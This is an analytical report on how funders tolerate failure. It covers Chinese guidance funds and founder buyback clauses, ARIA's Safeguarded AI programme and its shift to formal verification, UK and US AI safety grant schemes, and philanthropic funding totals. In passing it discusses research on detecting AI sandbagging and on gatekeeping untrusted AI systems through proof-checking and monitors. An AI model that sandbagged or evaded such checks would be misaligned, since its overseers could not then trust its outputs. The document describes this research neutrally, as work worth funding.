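Chinese investors have long had another way to limit their losses, which makes an investment in shares something like a loan. Suppose an investor pays 10 million yuan for shares, and the contract requires the founder to buy them back with simple interest of 8% a year if the company has not listed on a stock exchange within five years. If the company misses the deadline, the founder owes 14 million yuan, probably when the company is least able to help pay.

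Lawyers at the firm Zhong Lun estimate in Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) that over 90% of Chinese private equity and venture capital deals include such rights, and that about two thirds of these make the founder personally liable. Founders who cannot pay may lose their property, face travel restrictions and be put on a national credit blacklist. China has no national personal bankruptcy law, so they can owe the debt indefinitely. These terms show very little tolerance for failure, since a blacklisted founder in effect cannot start another company.

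Investors rarely used redemption clauses while companies could list easily. When regulators tightened scrutiny of new listings in 2023 and 2024, many companies missed their deadlines for listing. Exits through buybacks nearly tripled in 2023, to 641, and rose another 68% in the first nine months of 2024 compared with a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Chinese startups suffer as IPO freeze prompts investors to exercise redemption rights* (2024). After the investor Luxin Capital sued one startup over an unfulfilled buyback, the startup disclosed that a court had frozen its controlling shareholder's property. The company's secretary said business had been very good when the clause was agreed.

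State investors have a particular reason to want buyback clauses, which can protect them from blame. "Redemption rights are often agreed merely for procedural compliance to avoid liability," a director of a state-owned investment group told Reuters. The director sympathised with the companies but said that state funds could not avoid audits and inspections.

Investors recover little money through buyback clauses. Lifeng Partners, a Shanghai law firm, analysed hundreds of court decisions and found that judges sided with investors in over 82% of buyback disputes. Investors got all their money back at the enforcement stage in only 4.62% of the cases, according to Caixin's *China's PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024). Industry insiders cited in the article estimate that fewer than one company in five can meet its obligations after losing such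 a case.

These figures probably understate how well the clauses work. A founder who can pay has good reason to settle before a court gets involved, so the cases that reach enforcement are likely to be the hopeless ones. Investors may also have recovered part of their money in some of the other 95%. Even so, a state investor that sues over a failed startup is unlikely to recover much.

A state fund may sue to enforce a buyback right even when the right is worthless, because a manager who waives it has, on paper, given away public property. A manager who sues and recovers nothing has still followed procedure. Shenzhen Capital Group, a large venture firm backed by the local government, issued at least 41 tender notices related to litigation between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024, and 35 of them concerned buybacks. One investor's buyback demand can prompt others, because no investor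 wants to hold shares in a company that has spent its cash repaying the rest.

Liability exemptions may do less than their designers hope to discourage state funds from enforcing buybacks. They protect people who followed proper procedure, and an auditor could reasonably think that this includes enforcing every right in the contract, so exemptions might lead to more lawsuits. The Guangdong draft lets the government write off losses, but doesn't protect a manager who decides not to enforce a buyback. Adding that protection would be an easy way to test how serious the province is about tolerating losses.

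Fear of auditors explains only part of this, since private investors use the same clauses. Tom Jing, a partner at a venture firm, told Reuters that investors need protection from founders who waste money, infringe patents or abruptly switch from biotechnology to chemicals. His argument supports clauses triggered by misconduct, but it is weak support for those triggered by a missed listing, which can happen to an honest founder when a regulator changes its mind.

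### What had changed by 2026

Officials continued in the same direction in 2026, but with more controls. In January the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, issued rules on where government funds could invest. NDRC's *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026) repeats the call to invest early, in small companies and for the long term, and forbids funds to use debt disguised as equity in ways that add to local governments' hidden debts. The ban targets governments' own borrowing, so it probably doesn't affect ordinary buyback agreements with founders. In the same month Anhui province raised the losses it would tolerate in its angel funds to as much as 80%, according to GMT8 Press' *Anhui* (2026).

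Caixin's *Why China's Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026) reports that by February people in the industry were urging investors to use buyback clauses in a "reasonable" way, and guidance was shifting towards more flexible ways to exit investments. The main reason seems to have been that the clauses were not working. Investors who give up on lawsuits because founders have no money left have not necessarily become more tolerant of failure, though founders may still benefit.

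In June the State Council called for strict control over new government investment funds. Zhou (2026) reports in *China unveils first top-level roadmap for private funds to boost innovation* that counties and districts may not, in principle, set up new funds, and that the government will encourage underperforming funds to restructure. Districts like Nanshan and Huangpu had offered some of the most generous loss limits, so fewer new district funds could mean fewer experiments with such limits.

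For the third premise, this is good evidence of Chinese governments' stated policy but weak evidence of their practice. The litigation figures, which date from 2024, before Document No. 1, show that state investors were then pursuing founders over failed companies. Finding out whether they have stopped would take data that neither Document No. 1 nor the Guangdong draft requires anyone to publish, such as how many managers lost public money and kept their jobs, and how many founders got a second investment.

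### Government venture funds in AI

Beraja and colleagues give the most detailed account of where the money went before the reforms. They assembled records of 1,863 government venture funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies, with $912 billion in total by mid-2023. Because funds often invest in other funds, they followed the money through up to four layers of ownership and connected more than 90% of it to companies that produce something. They identified AI companies by searching business registrations for keywords, and found that government funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 of them since 2000. AI companies received 23% of the government funds' investment, close to their 21% share of private funds' investment.

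Private funds cluster in rich coastal regions, and some poorer provinces have almost none. The distribution of government funds follows that of AI companies much more closely, though government funds are somewhat overrepresented in poorer provinces.

Government and private funds also chose different companies. At the time of investment, companies backed by private funds had produced about three times as much AI software as those backed by government funds. The government-backed companies then grew faster, increasing their output by around 500% by the end of 2023, but they did not catch up because they had started with much less.

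Private investors tended to follow government funds. Of the 4,115 AI companies that had both kinds of investor, about 71% got government money first. Private funds were much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly than when it had invested through another fund, especially if the company had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat a direct choice as a sign that the company suits the government's plans. They could not establish how government funds identified promising companies, and they acknowledge that political connections or corruption may explain some of the private interest.

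State funds, though supposedly timid, backed companies with weaker records than private investors did. One explanation is that a fund required to invest in its own province has to choose among the companies there. Another is that officials risk less by backing a company with a weak record when the investment serves an approved policy. In either case, the study measures something closer to risk appetite than tolerance for failure, because it covers what the funds bought but has no data on what happened to managers and founders when a company collapsed.

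The study also leaves open whether the money was well spent. Companies that received government investment may have differed from others in ways the data don't capture, and a count of software products doesn't measure their quality. Beraja and colleagues conclude that more evidence is needed on whether the resulting innovation justifies the investment, and whether other policies would have achieved more with the same money.

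### Sharing the gains instead of the losses

Israel's Yozma programme used a different method to attract private investors to risky companies. It began in 1993 with $100 million of public money, most of which went into ten new venture funds. The state supplied around 40% of each fund, and the private partners could buy out the state's share within five years for roughly what it had paid, plus interest.

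Suppose a $20 million fund includes $8 million from the state, and the private partners can buy the state's share for $10 million. If the fund doubles in value to $40 million, they buy the share and keep $30 million instead of $24 million. If the fund falls to $10 million, they don't buy it, and they receive $6 million, half of what they invested. In the many Chinese guidance funds that pay private investors first, the partners would receive all $10 million and lose only $2 million. Israel's buyout option therefore rewarded private investors for finding successful companies, while the Chinese arrangement mostly reduces their losses on bad investments.

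Guangdong's draft is closer to the Israeli idea, since the government may give up part of its gains to partners and managers but may not guarantee anyone's capital. A larger share of the gains is attractive only if there are gains to share, so this incentive would greatly help a company that sells AI security software but do almost nothing for alignment theory.

### What reaches safety research

The national fund's three regional funds have reached preliminary agreements in fields including AI, chips, quantum technology and aerospace. That list has no separate item for AI safety, but a company selling safety tools could still qualify as an AI company. The data on earlier funds don't separate out safety either, because Beraja and colleagues searched for terms such as "deep learning", "facial recognition" and "robotics". A company that tests models for dangerous behaviour and one that makes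 surveillance cameras would both count as AI, so nobody can tell from these data how much of the $184 billion paid for safety.

Local plans give some idea of what officials want. Shenzhen's AI plan for 2025 and 2026 includes making large models more trustworthy and reliable, according to the trade site Laoyaoba. This is one of many technical goals in the plan, alongside breakthroughs in chips, robots and self-driving cars. The headline targets are more than 3,000 AI companies and annual growth above 20%. The plan does not commit any fund to invest.

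The design of guidance funds makes some kinds of safety work much easier to support than others. Under the NDRC rules, each province lists its priority fields by specific industry, using the national classification of industries. A company that sells evaluation software should fit somewhere on that list, but a university interpretability group does not belong to an industry in this sense. Similarly, under Document No. 1, national science projects support early research and investment funds help turn the results into products.

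Most exploratory safety work in China therefore needs other funding. Researchers do it at universities and state-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which rely far more on public research funding than on equity investment. AI companies also pay for some safety work on their own models. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main government funder of basic research, can support projects with no prospect of a product. If guidance funds tolerated more losses, the change would affect these researchers mainly if they left to start companies.

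Guidance funds have one advantage over private venture capital, which is that their owners can judge them on policy results instead of profit. A government that wanted more safety research could make it one of the results it measured. A fund might then back an evaluation company with poor commercial prospects because other developers would use its tests. More tolerance for failure would not have this effect without a change in the fund's instructions. A manager who is protected from blame but told to prioritize chips and robots will probably take more risks in those industries.

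The Shenzhen guidelines on failed projects may matter more to researchers than any of the rules for funds. If a university team in the city spends three years looking for signs of deception inside a model and finds nothing reliable, it should be able to apply for government money again without a mark on its record. But reviewers who remember the failure can still prefer another team's proposal.

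## Public research agencies with permission to fail

A public research agency doesn't need to own shares or find a buyer for them, so it can fund the university teams that venture capitalists and guidance funds mostly cannot. But it spends taxpayers' money, so its officials may have to explain failed projects to politicians. Britain tried to make this easier by allowing for failure in the law that created ARIA.

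### What the 2022 Act allows

Under section 3 of its founding Act, headed *Ambitious research, development and exploitation: tolerance to failure*, ARIA "may give particular weight" in any of its work to the potential benefits of research "that carries a high risk of failure". The same applies to developing and exploiting scientific knowledge, so ARIA can back risky products as well as risky experiments.

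Section 3 uses the word "may", so ARIA could fund only safe projects without breaching it. Despite its heading, the section is about risk appetite, since it concerns what ARIA chooses to back. It doesn't protect a researcher whose project fails or require ARIA to consider that person again. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) goes a little further and describes tolerance of failure as part of the culture that the government expected ARIA to have. Section 3 is probably most useful as a defence, because an official facing a hostile parliamentary committee can reply that Parliament approved of taking such risks.

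The Act also does not specify which subjects ARIA should research. ARIA must consider the benefit to Britain through economic growth, scientific innovation or quality of life, but almost any successful research could contribute to one of those.

### Who chooses projects and who answers for them

A conventional research council usually asks outside specialists to review each proposal, and a panel then ranks the proposals. One that one reviewer loves and another thinks hopeless tends to lose to one that both find sound. At ARIA, a programme director chooses a goal, publishes the argument for it in a "programme thesis", and then looks for teams whose projects fit together. Evaluators from inside and outside ARIA help assess proposals, but the director has much more freedom than a council official to pick an unpopular one and to change the plan later.

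Ministers have limited means of punishing ARIA for a bad choice. According to the Department's notes, they can demand information and can order ARIA to stop a project on national security grounds. They can remove its executives from the board only on those same grounds. The chief executive can serve at most two terms of up to five years each. Ministers cannot dissolve the agency until late February 2032, and then only with Parliament's approval.

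ARIA therefore answers mostly for its work as a whole, while the manager of a Chinese guidance fund may have to account for each failed investment. But ministers still control ARIA's funding, so the Act protects the agency's existence better than its budget. A seven-year interpretability project that began in 2027 would also continue after that protection ends.

### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

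ARIA's largest test of these freedoms in AI safety is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme running from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its first director was David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer. He wanted to use very capable AI systems without trusting them. The systems would stay inside a secure facility and produce narrower AI tools for jobs such as balancing an electricity grid, and each tool would come with a mathematical guarantee of safety.

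In rough outline, people and AI systems would first write a mathematical model of a power grid and a specification, which might limit how much a new controller can raise the chance of a blackout. The AI system would then search for a controller and a proof that it meets the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and the controller would go into service only if the proof passes. While the controller runs, a monitor would compare the real grid with the model, and a backup would take over if the two diverge.

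This works because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. An untrusted system can search for the proof, since a false one would fail the check. However, the guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If the model omits one of the ways power lines fail, the grid may lose power even though the proof is valid.

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. The first covered the tools, including the mathematical theory, the software for storing and checking proofs, and ways for people to review them. The second covered the machine learning needed to make AI systems good at using those tools. The third applied the method to real problems such as energy networks and clinical trials. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised thesis, that the original thesis also had the political aim of building a consensus that powerful AI should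 reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs in this way.

ARIA planned to spend £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, on a single award for machine learning. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing proposals, then opened the competition to everyone in June 2025. ARIA's call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required the winner to be a British non-profit with excellent security and at least £3.6 million in conditional promises from other funders. Universities could not host the work directly. Applicants could use up to 10 pages for their technical plans and up to 40 for how they would govern the organisation.

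ARIA was fairly tolerant of failure in its technical questions. It encouraged applicants to list many research directions and expected them to drop most as they learned what worked. It also asked them to predict how much of their progress would come from their own work and how much from general improvements in AI.

### Why ARIA cancelled the £18 million award

General improvements in AI led ARIA to abandon the competition without a winner. Applications were due on 1 October 2025. Around that time, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose no team, because he now expected many of the capabilities the winner was supposed to develop to "come online soon by default". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, he recalls that it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the competition so late until the chief technology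 officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call.

Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He was responding to a run of four or five models rather than to one surprising result.

His reasoning resembles that of a philanthropist who asks whether the work would happen anyway. Suppose the £18 million had a 30% chance of producing something worth £100 million to the public. The expected benefit would be £30 million, which easily justifies the cost. But if there is a 70% chance that AI companies will produce an equivalent anyway, only £9 million of that benefit is due to the award. With these invented figures, the award is worth making only if that chance is below 40%. A few strong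 models could raise an informed person's estimate from below 40% to above it, even if the research looked as promising as ever.

The argument applies better to the technical half of the award than to the organisational half. AI companies might well build models that are good at writing proofs, but they would not, by default, build an independent non-profit with a board whose only duty is to humanity at large. Most of those 50 pages were supposed to describe such an organisation.

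### Assurance tools and cybersecurity

ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, argues that AI systems now write software far faster than anyone can check it, and that formal verification could close the gap. Formal verification means proving that a system meets its specification in every case the model covers, whereas ordinary testing tries only some cases. Her team is building an open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs together. The original third area is now the second, and it starts with cybersecurity.

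DARPA, the American defence research agency on which Britain broadly modelled ARIA, set a good precedent in cybersecurity. Its HACMS programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Writing the proofs took so much labour that few others had the resources to copy it. AI may now reduce that labour enough to make such proofs practical for ordinary infrastructure, just as it makes attacks on that infrastructure easier.

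ARIA's main *Safeguarded AI* page describes a call, which closed on 1 July 2026, for teams to build and verify security-critical software and for another group to attack it. ARIA has since opened a second route for builders, with rolling applications that it reviews quarterly. Those teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a central partner will try to break each system they verify, according to the programme's funding page.

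The toolkit may also make AI more capable. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on it because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. A program can pass every test and still contain a serious error, whereas a valid proof has to cover all cases. Models trained this way should write more secure software and will probably reason better in general.

### Tolerance or a retreat

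ARIA's defenders can point out that the cancellation cost very little. The agency stopped before paying the main award, no existing grantee lost money, and contracts for the tools continued unchanged. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications in areas like energy, but let the first-round projects run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for the best of them. Dalrymple publicly admitted that he had misjudged the pace of AI, and later chose to become the programme's technical adviser. Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the beginning, took over Dalrymple's job. A director at an agency that punished people for mistaken plans might well have awarded the £18 million just to avoid admitting the mistake.

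Some of the remaining research is long-term. Ammann compares the ambition of the theoretical work to that of the 1970 relational model, which most business databases still use. Few investors would fund such work, but its funding has increased.

Some evidence supports the sceptics. Dalrymple said he favoured cybersecurity because shorter timelines meant the programme had to have an impact sooner, and because feedback comes much faster in information technology. Eight-week sprints suit work that shows results quickly. The programme also gave up its most ambitious political goal, because Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The original plan was meant for a world in which AI companies' models might not remain reasonably steerable. The programme now depends more on those models, and one of the open questions in Ammann's thesis is whether it is safe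 to assume they will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

The decision looks more like a sensible response to new information than a loss of nerve, since ARIA gave a specific reason and other people's measurements supported it. The move to cybersecurity is harder to separate from a preference for quick results, because quick results are one of the stated reasons for it. Either way, the decision didn't test ARIA's tolerance for failure, because nobody had made an attempt that failed. ARIA used its option to stop before the first large payment, much as a venture capitalist might. A real test will come when a team that has spent two years on the theory with little to show for it asks ARIA for more money.

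Applicants who were not ARIA grantees probably fared worst. Some may have spent the summer writing up to 50 pages and securing promises of £3.6 million for a competition that ended without a winner. ARIA was entitled to stop the competition, but researchers who remember this may hesitate to put so much work into its next large call.

### Failures that teach something

In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (2023), Adam Russell argues that a research agency should value a failure only if it can learn from it, which he calls "intelligible failure". Russell worked at American advanced research agencies for 11 years and in 2022 became the temporary leader of a new one for health. A failure merely wastes money if it comes from carelessness or low standards and leaves nobody able to tell whether the work contributed anything.

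Russell recommends that programme managers record their predictions of success before a project starts, examine afterwards what went right and wrong, and use the results to test their beliefs about how to run an agency. Suppose an agency funds twenty projects and gives each a 15% chance of success. It should expect about three to succeed. If ten or more do, which has a probability of about one in 4,000 when the outcomes are independent, the projects were almost certainly safer than the agency claimed. Without the original estimates, that result would look like a great success. If none succeed, which would happen about 4% of the time, officials may have been too hopeful.

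By unofficial consensus, public research agencies that are permitted to fail should succeed with between 5% and 30% of their programmes. Russell worries that, under pressure from supporters who want results within months, an agency may drift towards problems that already have solutions because these protect its reputation and budget. He calls this drift "solvationism" and suggests that published risk estimates and failure rates would expose it. He concedes that they would also open the agency to criticism, which may be why few agencies publish them.

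By this standard, Safeguarded AI's change of course was partly intelligible. ARIA published its assumptions in 2024 and later identified one that had proved false, namely that companies might not openly release high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses. Other funders can learn from that. But because the award was cancelled, nobody learned whether a dedicated team could have made AI systems good at this kind of proof, or whether a non-profit with such strict governance could have hired the people it needed.

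The interpretability team with the 15% chance could fail with or without teaching other teams something. If it records in advance which internal signals should reveal sandbagging, and then finds that none of them do in several kinds of model, other teams can avoid those signals. If it changes methods every few months and keeps poor notes, the next team may repeat its work. A funder that forgives both kinds of failure equally will get less for its money than one that asks for the record. The lemonade sellers on a fixed wage also explored but kept worse records.

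### The Alignment Project and AI Forge

Two newer schemes directly fund the kinds of research that ARIA's Act does not mention. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and private donors. AISI later announced another £12 million. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, handled a Canadian government contribution of up to $1 million, reserved for researchers in Canada.

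AI Forge is an American programme that DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation, the main government funder of basic research outside medicine. It pays universities to research interpretability and ways to keep AI systems under control and robust to attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the spending on the grounds that industry underfunds these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". DARPA hopes to reduce the risk enough for AI companies to invest in the same research later. It expects grantees to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so that every developer can use them.

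DARPA's aims are also military, since it wants AI that armed forces can rely on in life-or-death situations. Better explanations of a model's decisions could help any user, but some people would not count a more dependable weapon as a safety gain.

| | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Length of award | 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 if AISI pays directly | 12 months |
| Size of award | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle |
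| Who can lead | Researchers in any country, including some at companies | American universities and military academies |
| Reporting | Typically monthly calls, then a final report | A closing demonstration to the programme's council |
| If the work falls short | A formal review, which may end funding or seek a partial refund | No rule in the public description of the process |
| Next round | Unlikely in 2026 | About every six months |

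The Alignment Project's terms are clearer about unfinished work than about disappointing results. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a team that cannot complete its project must report this quickly, and reviewers then decide what to do. The funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back "unless valid reasons are provided". A team that runs all its experiments without finding anything has presumably completed its project and can deliver a paper saying so. An honest technical dead end halfway through ought to count as a valid reason, but it is up to the reviewers whether it does.

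Payment normally comes monthly, after the work, and depends on reports against milestones. The choice of milestones therefore affects how much failure is tolerated. A researcher can meet "Test four methods by June" even if all four methods fail, whereas "Detect sandbagging 90% of the time by June" would push a sensible researcher towards an easier problem. Payment in arrears also makes failure more dangerous for a small non-profit than for a university. A team that spends £40,000 a month has to find that sum before each payment arrives, and would be at serious financial risk if a review delayed one.

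*About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, describes a process that begins with a five-page abstract and a pitch and ends with a demonstration of results. A demonstration suits a working tool better than a well-documented negative result. The $1.5 million cap includes salaries and overheads but not computing, which teams request separately. DARPA's earlier plans were more flexible, and *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* mentioned awards from $750,000 to $3 million or higher.

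Neither scheme includes an explicit promise, like the one in Shenzhen's research guidelines, that an honest failure will not stop someone from applying again. Having another round to apply to may matter just as much. AISI wrote in *Our priority research areas* that it expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. It now thinks a similar programme is unlikely this year, though it plans other academic grants. A team that began a one-year alignment project in early 2026 will soon need a new funder, however well the work has gone. AI Forge has already asked for a second set of abstracts, due on 6 November 2026, with awards of about the same size, according to Manifund.

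DARPA revises AI Forge's research agenda every six months. This makes sense when AI changes so quickly, but a team in the middle of a long investigation may find that its question is no longer on the list. The first version listed five challenges in interpretability. The second cycle has two, along with a new area called AI assurance, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

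Both schemes are a poor fit for the seven-year interpretability project. Suppose its team must win a new award whenever the old one runs out, and has an 80% chance each time, whatever the project's real prospects. With one-year awards, the team needs six renewals and has about a 26% chance of reaching the seventh year, so the project's overall chance of success falls from 15% to about 4%. With two-year awards, it needs only three renewals, and the chance of success is nearly 8%. Short awards would do less damage and would save money if reviewers could tell a doomed project from a promising one, but early evidence in interpretability is seldom good enough for that.

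A team could respond by dividing the work into pieces that each produce something within a year. This would often improve the research, because early tests catch bad ideas, but it would also favour pieces that are easy to demonstrate, such as finding sandbagging in a model the team itself trained to sandbag.

### The same permission for other research

ARIA's permission to take risks extends beyond safety research. In October 2025, while it was abandoning the £18 million award, the agency invited proposals from researchers to work with "AI Scientists", systems meant to carry out scientific research. ARIA's *AI Scientist Call* (2025) says the agency's mission requires "a high tolerance for failure", the same reason it might give for funding a doubtful safety project. An AI scientist could help find better safety methods or build more capable models, and ARIA's Act permits both equally.

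The Alignment Project and AI Forge fund safety research because officials set money aside specifically for alignment, interpretability and control. Their written terms allow, if anything, less room for failure than ARIA's. ARIA would probably get more safety research by hiring another programme director with a safety goal than by tolerating more failure across all its programmes.

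## Philanthropy and funding without a financial return

A donor who pays for alignment theory doesn't need to own or sell the results. The developer in the discussion of private capture turned down a safety project that cost 10 and had an expected public benefit of 40, because it would have kept only 4 of that benefit. A donor who wants to help the public can count the full 40.

The donor still has to compare that project with other uses of the money. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* calls the minimum expected return that justifies a grant its "bar for impact". If a donor's other grants bring benefits worth five times their cost, a project with benefits worth four times its cost falls below the bar, even if nobody else will fund it.

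Donors also have fewer people to answer to. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, Tuna said that governments have to justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders. She called the freedom to take risks one of philanthropy's "most underused" advantages, which implies that many donors with that freedom avoid risks.

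### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for using this freedom in 2016, when he was one of two people who approved every grant at Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy. He argued that a funder should compare grants by expected value. By that measure, a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieving nothing. He was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

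This reasoning alone makes the long shot only as good as the safe grant. To prefer long shots, a donor also has to believe that a few enormous successes account for most of the good philanthropy does, and that more cautious funders have left some of the best long shots unfunded. Karnofsky's evidence came mainly from history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving a billion lives, and the heiress Katharine McCormick funded early work on the contraceptive pill when hardly anyone else would.

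These cases show that huge successes happen, but people remember them because they succeeded. To judge the odds of success, a donor would also need to know how many equally bold grants failed, and few foundations have recorded this.

The strategy also requires many grants. If each project independently has a 10% chance of success, there is a 35% chance that all of them fail in a portfolio of ten, but only a 0.5% chance in a portfolio of fifty. A small foundation that follows Karnofsky's advice could easily spend all its money without funding a single success.

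Hits-based giving is a policy about how much risk to take, and it has little bearing on how a funder treats teams that fail. Coefficient looks for people with strong track records because it finds that past performance predicts future results. A grantmaker who applied that rule crudely would fund a very risky project that would probably fail, then reject the team's next application because it did. But the rule also counts a record of "insight" as well as execution, so a team that can show why its project failed still has evidence to offer.

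Coefficient has become more cautious since 2016. It now warns that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and that this can be a practical reason to choose the safer grant. It also tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and outputs that others can assess. The seven-year interpretability project would pass that test because everyone can say what detecting sandbagging would mean, but a theorist who suspects that the field is asking the wrong question might fail it.

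Coefficient describes three of its hits at length: David Baker's protein design laboratory, the American movement to allow more housing, and campaigns that persuaded over 2,700 companies to give up eggs from caged hens. It first funded the laboratory in 2017, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. None of the three hits is in AI safety. Coefficient was equally willing to accept failure in all these causes, and it funds AI safety because it has hired staff and set a budget for it. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, also needs no financial return, but Manifund reports that its AI funding goes more towards broadly beneficial uses and faster progress in capabilities than towards safety. This counts against the premise that a funder that tolerates failure will explore safety research even if nobody has asked for it.

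### What a donor may never find out

A donor who funds long shots can go many years without learning whether the strategy works. If a funder expects 5% of its grants to be hits but the true rate is 1%, it has an 82% chance of getting no hits in 20 grants. If the true rate is 5%, it still has a 36% chance of getting none, so 20 failures in a row would be weak evidence that its estimate was too high. An early response to Karnofsky, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 to anyone who would study the actual rate. Coefficient's staff now forecast each grant's chance of success and check the forecasts afterwards, and the organisation names some of its failures, including support for pandemic preparedness laws that mostly went unfunded.

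Forecasts are most useful when someone can eventually check the outcome. A grantmaker can check whether a team published its method more easily than whether the method made a catastrophe less likely. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* counts the MATS training programme among its early bets that paid off, because over 80% of MATS alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That is a good result for a training programme, but it doesn't show whether the programme reduced risk.

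It can be hard to tell even whether a grant did good or harm. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI later did influential safety research and became a leading developer of more capable models. People will judge the grant very differently depending on whether they think it mainly bought influence over how a powerful company handled safety or helped start a race.

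Donors also have blind spots, and the hits-based approach deliberately removes some of the usual protection against them. Karnofsky wanted few people to make each decision because committees tend to reject unusual ideas. He disclosed that he lived with friends who shared his interest in effective giving, and argued that excluding friends from advising him or seeking grants would deprive him of too much good advice. He may have been right, but a funder whose advisers all think alike can repeat the same mistake across many grants.

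The fifty grants with a 10% chance each might all depend on one belief, for example that AI systems will keep reasoning in words that people can read. If the belief has a 50% chance of being true, and each project has a 20% chance of working if it is, every grant still has a 10% chance of success. But the chance of at least one success drops from over 99% to about 50%. A donor can reduce this danger by funding people who disagree with each other, even if some of them must be wrong.

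Philanthropy has no market test. Unlike a company with a useless product, which eventually runs out of customers, a charity can continue as long as its donor believes in it. The people who would benefit from alignment research don't pay for it and have no way to complain. This is a fair objection to philanthropic funding, but customers are also poor judges of some safety work, such as monitoring tools. A donor might learn more by checking whether developers adopt a grantee's method, or by paying a rival team to try to break it.

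### What donors have promised and what they have paid

According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, and had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

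No other donor's total is nearly as large, according to Manifund's figures from the start of November. The figures are difficult to compare because donors variously report money they have committed, directed, recommended or "mobilised".

| Donor | 2025 | Plan or estimate for 2026 | What it had reported for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million committed | Over $1 billion | $352 million committed in August |
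| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | Over $130 million in AI resilience grants | No list of those grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million directed | $200 million, a target no longer on its website | No total |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million, including other causes | No total |
| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | About $100 million | Over $60 million mobilised by August |
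| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million recommended | $14–28 million for its main round | $63 million recommended in that round |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | No winners of its three 2026 calls |

Adding up a column would count some money twice, because large donors also give through smaller funders. For example, Moskovitz is funding $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is funding the rest.

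The gap between promises and payments is widest at the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". By 1 November it had not published a list of these grants, and AI safety researchers had no way to apply for funding. Across all its work, including curing diseases, the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements by late September and paid out nearly $200 million. It plans to invest more than $1 billion within a year, but measures progress towards that goal by agreements approved, not cash paid out. AI resilience also covers defence against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people, so not all of the $130 million is for safety research as defined here.

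### Whether governments have overtaken donors

According to one public dataset of the field's funding, compiled in 2026, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The dataset covers 2005 to June 2026 and includes about $764 million in itemised grants, which are those its compiler could find and list individually. About $339 million of the money it records comes from eight government bodies in Britain, North America, Australia and the European Union.

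The conclusion may be right for 2023, when Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI. For later years it conflicts with Coefficient's figures. The dataset records about $335 million from all funders from January 2024 to June 2026, while Coefficient says it alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. For 2024, the dataset records about $28 million in technical safety spending by Coefficient, a sixth of what Coefficient reports. Coefficient's figure also includes security and fieldbuilding, which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it.

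The method favours governments because they announce whole budgets at once, while philanthropists often publish grants late or not at all. The dataset counts ARIA's entire Safeguarded AI programme, which runs to the end of 2027, as $74 million. Manifund could not find the Resolution grant, Coefficient's largest ever in AI safety, in Coefficient's public database. Coefficient's totals are also biased in its favour, since they count a three-year commitment in the year it was made. Even so, the claim that governments have led since 2023 looks wrong.

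The dataset also includes only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability. Donors often support interpretability through general grants to organisations, and AI companies pay for it from their own budgets, so a list of grants labelled "interpretability" will miss most of the money.

### The grant to Resolution

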